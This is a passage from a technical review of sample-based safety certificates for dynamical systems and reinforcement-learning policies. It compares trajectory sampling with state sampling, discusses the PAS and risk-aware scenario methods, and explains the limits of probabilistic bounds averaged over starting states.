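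B could plausibly help with control design, but this remains to be shown. A controller that uses B to choose its inputs changes the closed loop, so the engineer would need new runs to test it. The controller might also evaluate B at states far from all the sampled runs, where the bound gives no assurance that B is correct.

### Comparison with sampling states

Rickard and colleagues also compare their method with one that samples pairs of a state and its successor and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. For a DC motor with two state variables, the state-sampling method needed 257,149 pairs and about 750 seconds. Their method used 1,000 runs, took 0.9 seconds, and gave ε = 0.01 at the same 99% confidence.

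The state-sampling method shows, with 99% confidence, that every trajectory is safe, whereas the certificate learned from runs allows 1% of them to fail. The sample counts are not directly comparable because each run contains many transitions. With a horizon of 100 steps, as in the two-variable benchmark, 1,000 runs contain 100,000 transitions, about two fifths of the number of pairs.

The numbers are similar for a jet engine model in continuous time. The state-sampling method needed 257,149 pairs and 5,123 seconds to cover every trajectory, while 1,000 runs took 367 seconds and gave ε = 0.015.

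The state-sampling method becomes impractical with four state variables. Rickard and colleagues calculate that for one such system, even 10¹⁹ pairs would give a confidence of practically zero. Sampling whole trajectories gave ε = 0.020 at β = 10⁻⁵ from 1,000 runs of the discrete-time version of the system, and ε = 0.21 from 100 runs of the continuous-time version. For a system of this size, the only statement available from either method is about most trajectories.

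### Reachable tubes and learned policies

Some methods that use other kinds of certificates also test runs directly. Albert Lin and Somil Bansal do this for neural reachable tubes. A reachable tube contains the states from which the system may end up in an unsafe region within a given time, even under the best control. A neural network approximates the tube by learning a value for each state, and states with values above a threshold count as safe. Because the network makes errors, Lin and Bansal draw random states from this supposedly safe set, run the learned controller from each one and count the failures. From the count, they bound the share of the set from which the controller fails. Raising the threshold shrinks the set and usually reduces the bound.

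Reinforcement learning produces controllers called policies, and the engineer usually has no formula for the resulting closed loop. In *PAS*, Singh and Easwaran (2024) sample complete runs of a trained policy. The simulator assigns a penalty to every step in an unsafe region, and a run fails if its total penalty, with later steps weighted slightly less, exceeds a threshold. Singh and Easwaran set aside the k failing runs and fit a linear barrier function to the rest, and this function defines a "barrier region". They compute ε from k, N and β with the formula that Xue and colleagues used.

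Their ε bounds the probability that the cost a run collects inside the barrier region exceeds the threshold. The region's shape does not affect ε. The cost inside any region is at most the total cost, so testing the total cost directly covers every region at once. The barrier function in this method describes where the runs went, and ε does not bound how often the one-step condition fails.

With 10,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁵, a well-trained policy for steering around an obstacle received a safety probability of at least 0.997, and a briefly trained one received 0.333. Yet 2,431 of the well-trained policy's recorded states in the barrier region were inside the unsafe area. This is partly because each unsafe step adds 10 to a run's cost and the threshold is 20, so a run can spend two steps in the unsafe area and still pass.

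Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, also sample runs of a policy, but they label each run as a whole. This covers constraints that no single state can violate, such as a limit on average speed. They use two barrier functions, a stricter and a looser one, and report a lower and an upper bound on the chance that a run violates the constraint. They treat states that only the looser barrier accepts as uncertain, and train the policy further from initial states that lead to them.

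For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the lower and upper bounds were 0.11 and 0.41 after the first phase of training and 0.09 and 0.18 after the second. For a cart balancing a pole, they were 0.21 and 0.48 after the first phase and 0.10 and 0.15 after the second. Ordinary training for the same additional time left the upper bound at 0.45 for Ant and 0.43 for the cart. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs at 99.9% confidence.

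Their formula for these bounds omits a term of about ln(1/β)/N. For a barrier with one parameter and no failing runs, it gives a bound of 0, but 1,000 safe runs justify a bound of only 0.007. The difference is small at the violation rates in their experiments.

The approach relies on training runs being representative of deployment runs. The second phase deliberately changes where runs start, so the final bounds apply to deployment only if the engineer samples the test runs' initial states from those that deployment will produce.

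### What an average over starts hides

All the bounds from sampled runs limit the failure probability averaged over μ0. With ε = 0.01, starts in a region with 2% of the probability may fail half the time if all other starts are safe. If the region has 1%, every start in it may fail. In general, the failure rate within a region of probability p ≥ ε can be as high as ε/p.

This matters when the dangerous starts have something in common. Suppose 2% of a vehicle's trips begin on ice. A 1% bound on the failure rate over all trips still allows the vehicle to lose control on half of the icy ones. To bound the failure rate on ice by 1%, the engineer needs ε = 0.0002 overall, or about 15,000 safe runs at β = 0.05. Testing icy starts separately takes 299 safe runs, but the engineer has to think of the condition in advance.

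The bound also depends on real runs starting from μ0. If they start from a different distribution, the chance of failure can be C_0 times larger, where C_0 is the density ratio between the real starts and the sampled ones. Sampling whole runs removes the ratios for later times but not this one. For example, if the engineer draws starting prices uniformly from 0.5 to 0.6 and real ones are uniform between 0.50 and 0.51, then C_0 is 10, and a bound of 1% becomes 10%.

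Each bound covers one run. Over 100 independent runs, each with a 1% chance of failure, a system has about a 63% chance of failing at least once. If the dynamics are deterministic and the system always starts in the same place, it fails either every time or never.

The statement covers trajectories only up to the horizon T. For the point that moves around a circle with a faulty arc, there is a 74% probability that 299 runs of 100 steps are all safe. In that case the engineer correctly concludes that at most 1% of such runs fail, although every trajectory eventually reaches the arc. The last-exit theorem of Wang and Jungers has no time limit, but applying it requires a way to recognize that a run will never leave.

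A longer horizon does not increase the number of runs the bound requires, since neither formula contains T. It does make each run take longer, and for a learned certificate it also reduces how much B may rise at each step. A certificate that is allowed a large rise per step at T = 100 may therefore fail on most runs at T = 10,000, even if the system stays safe.
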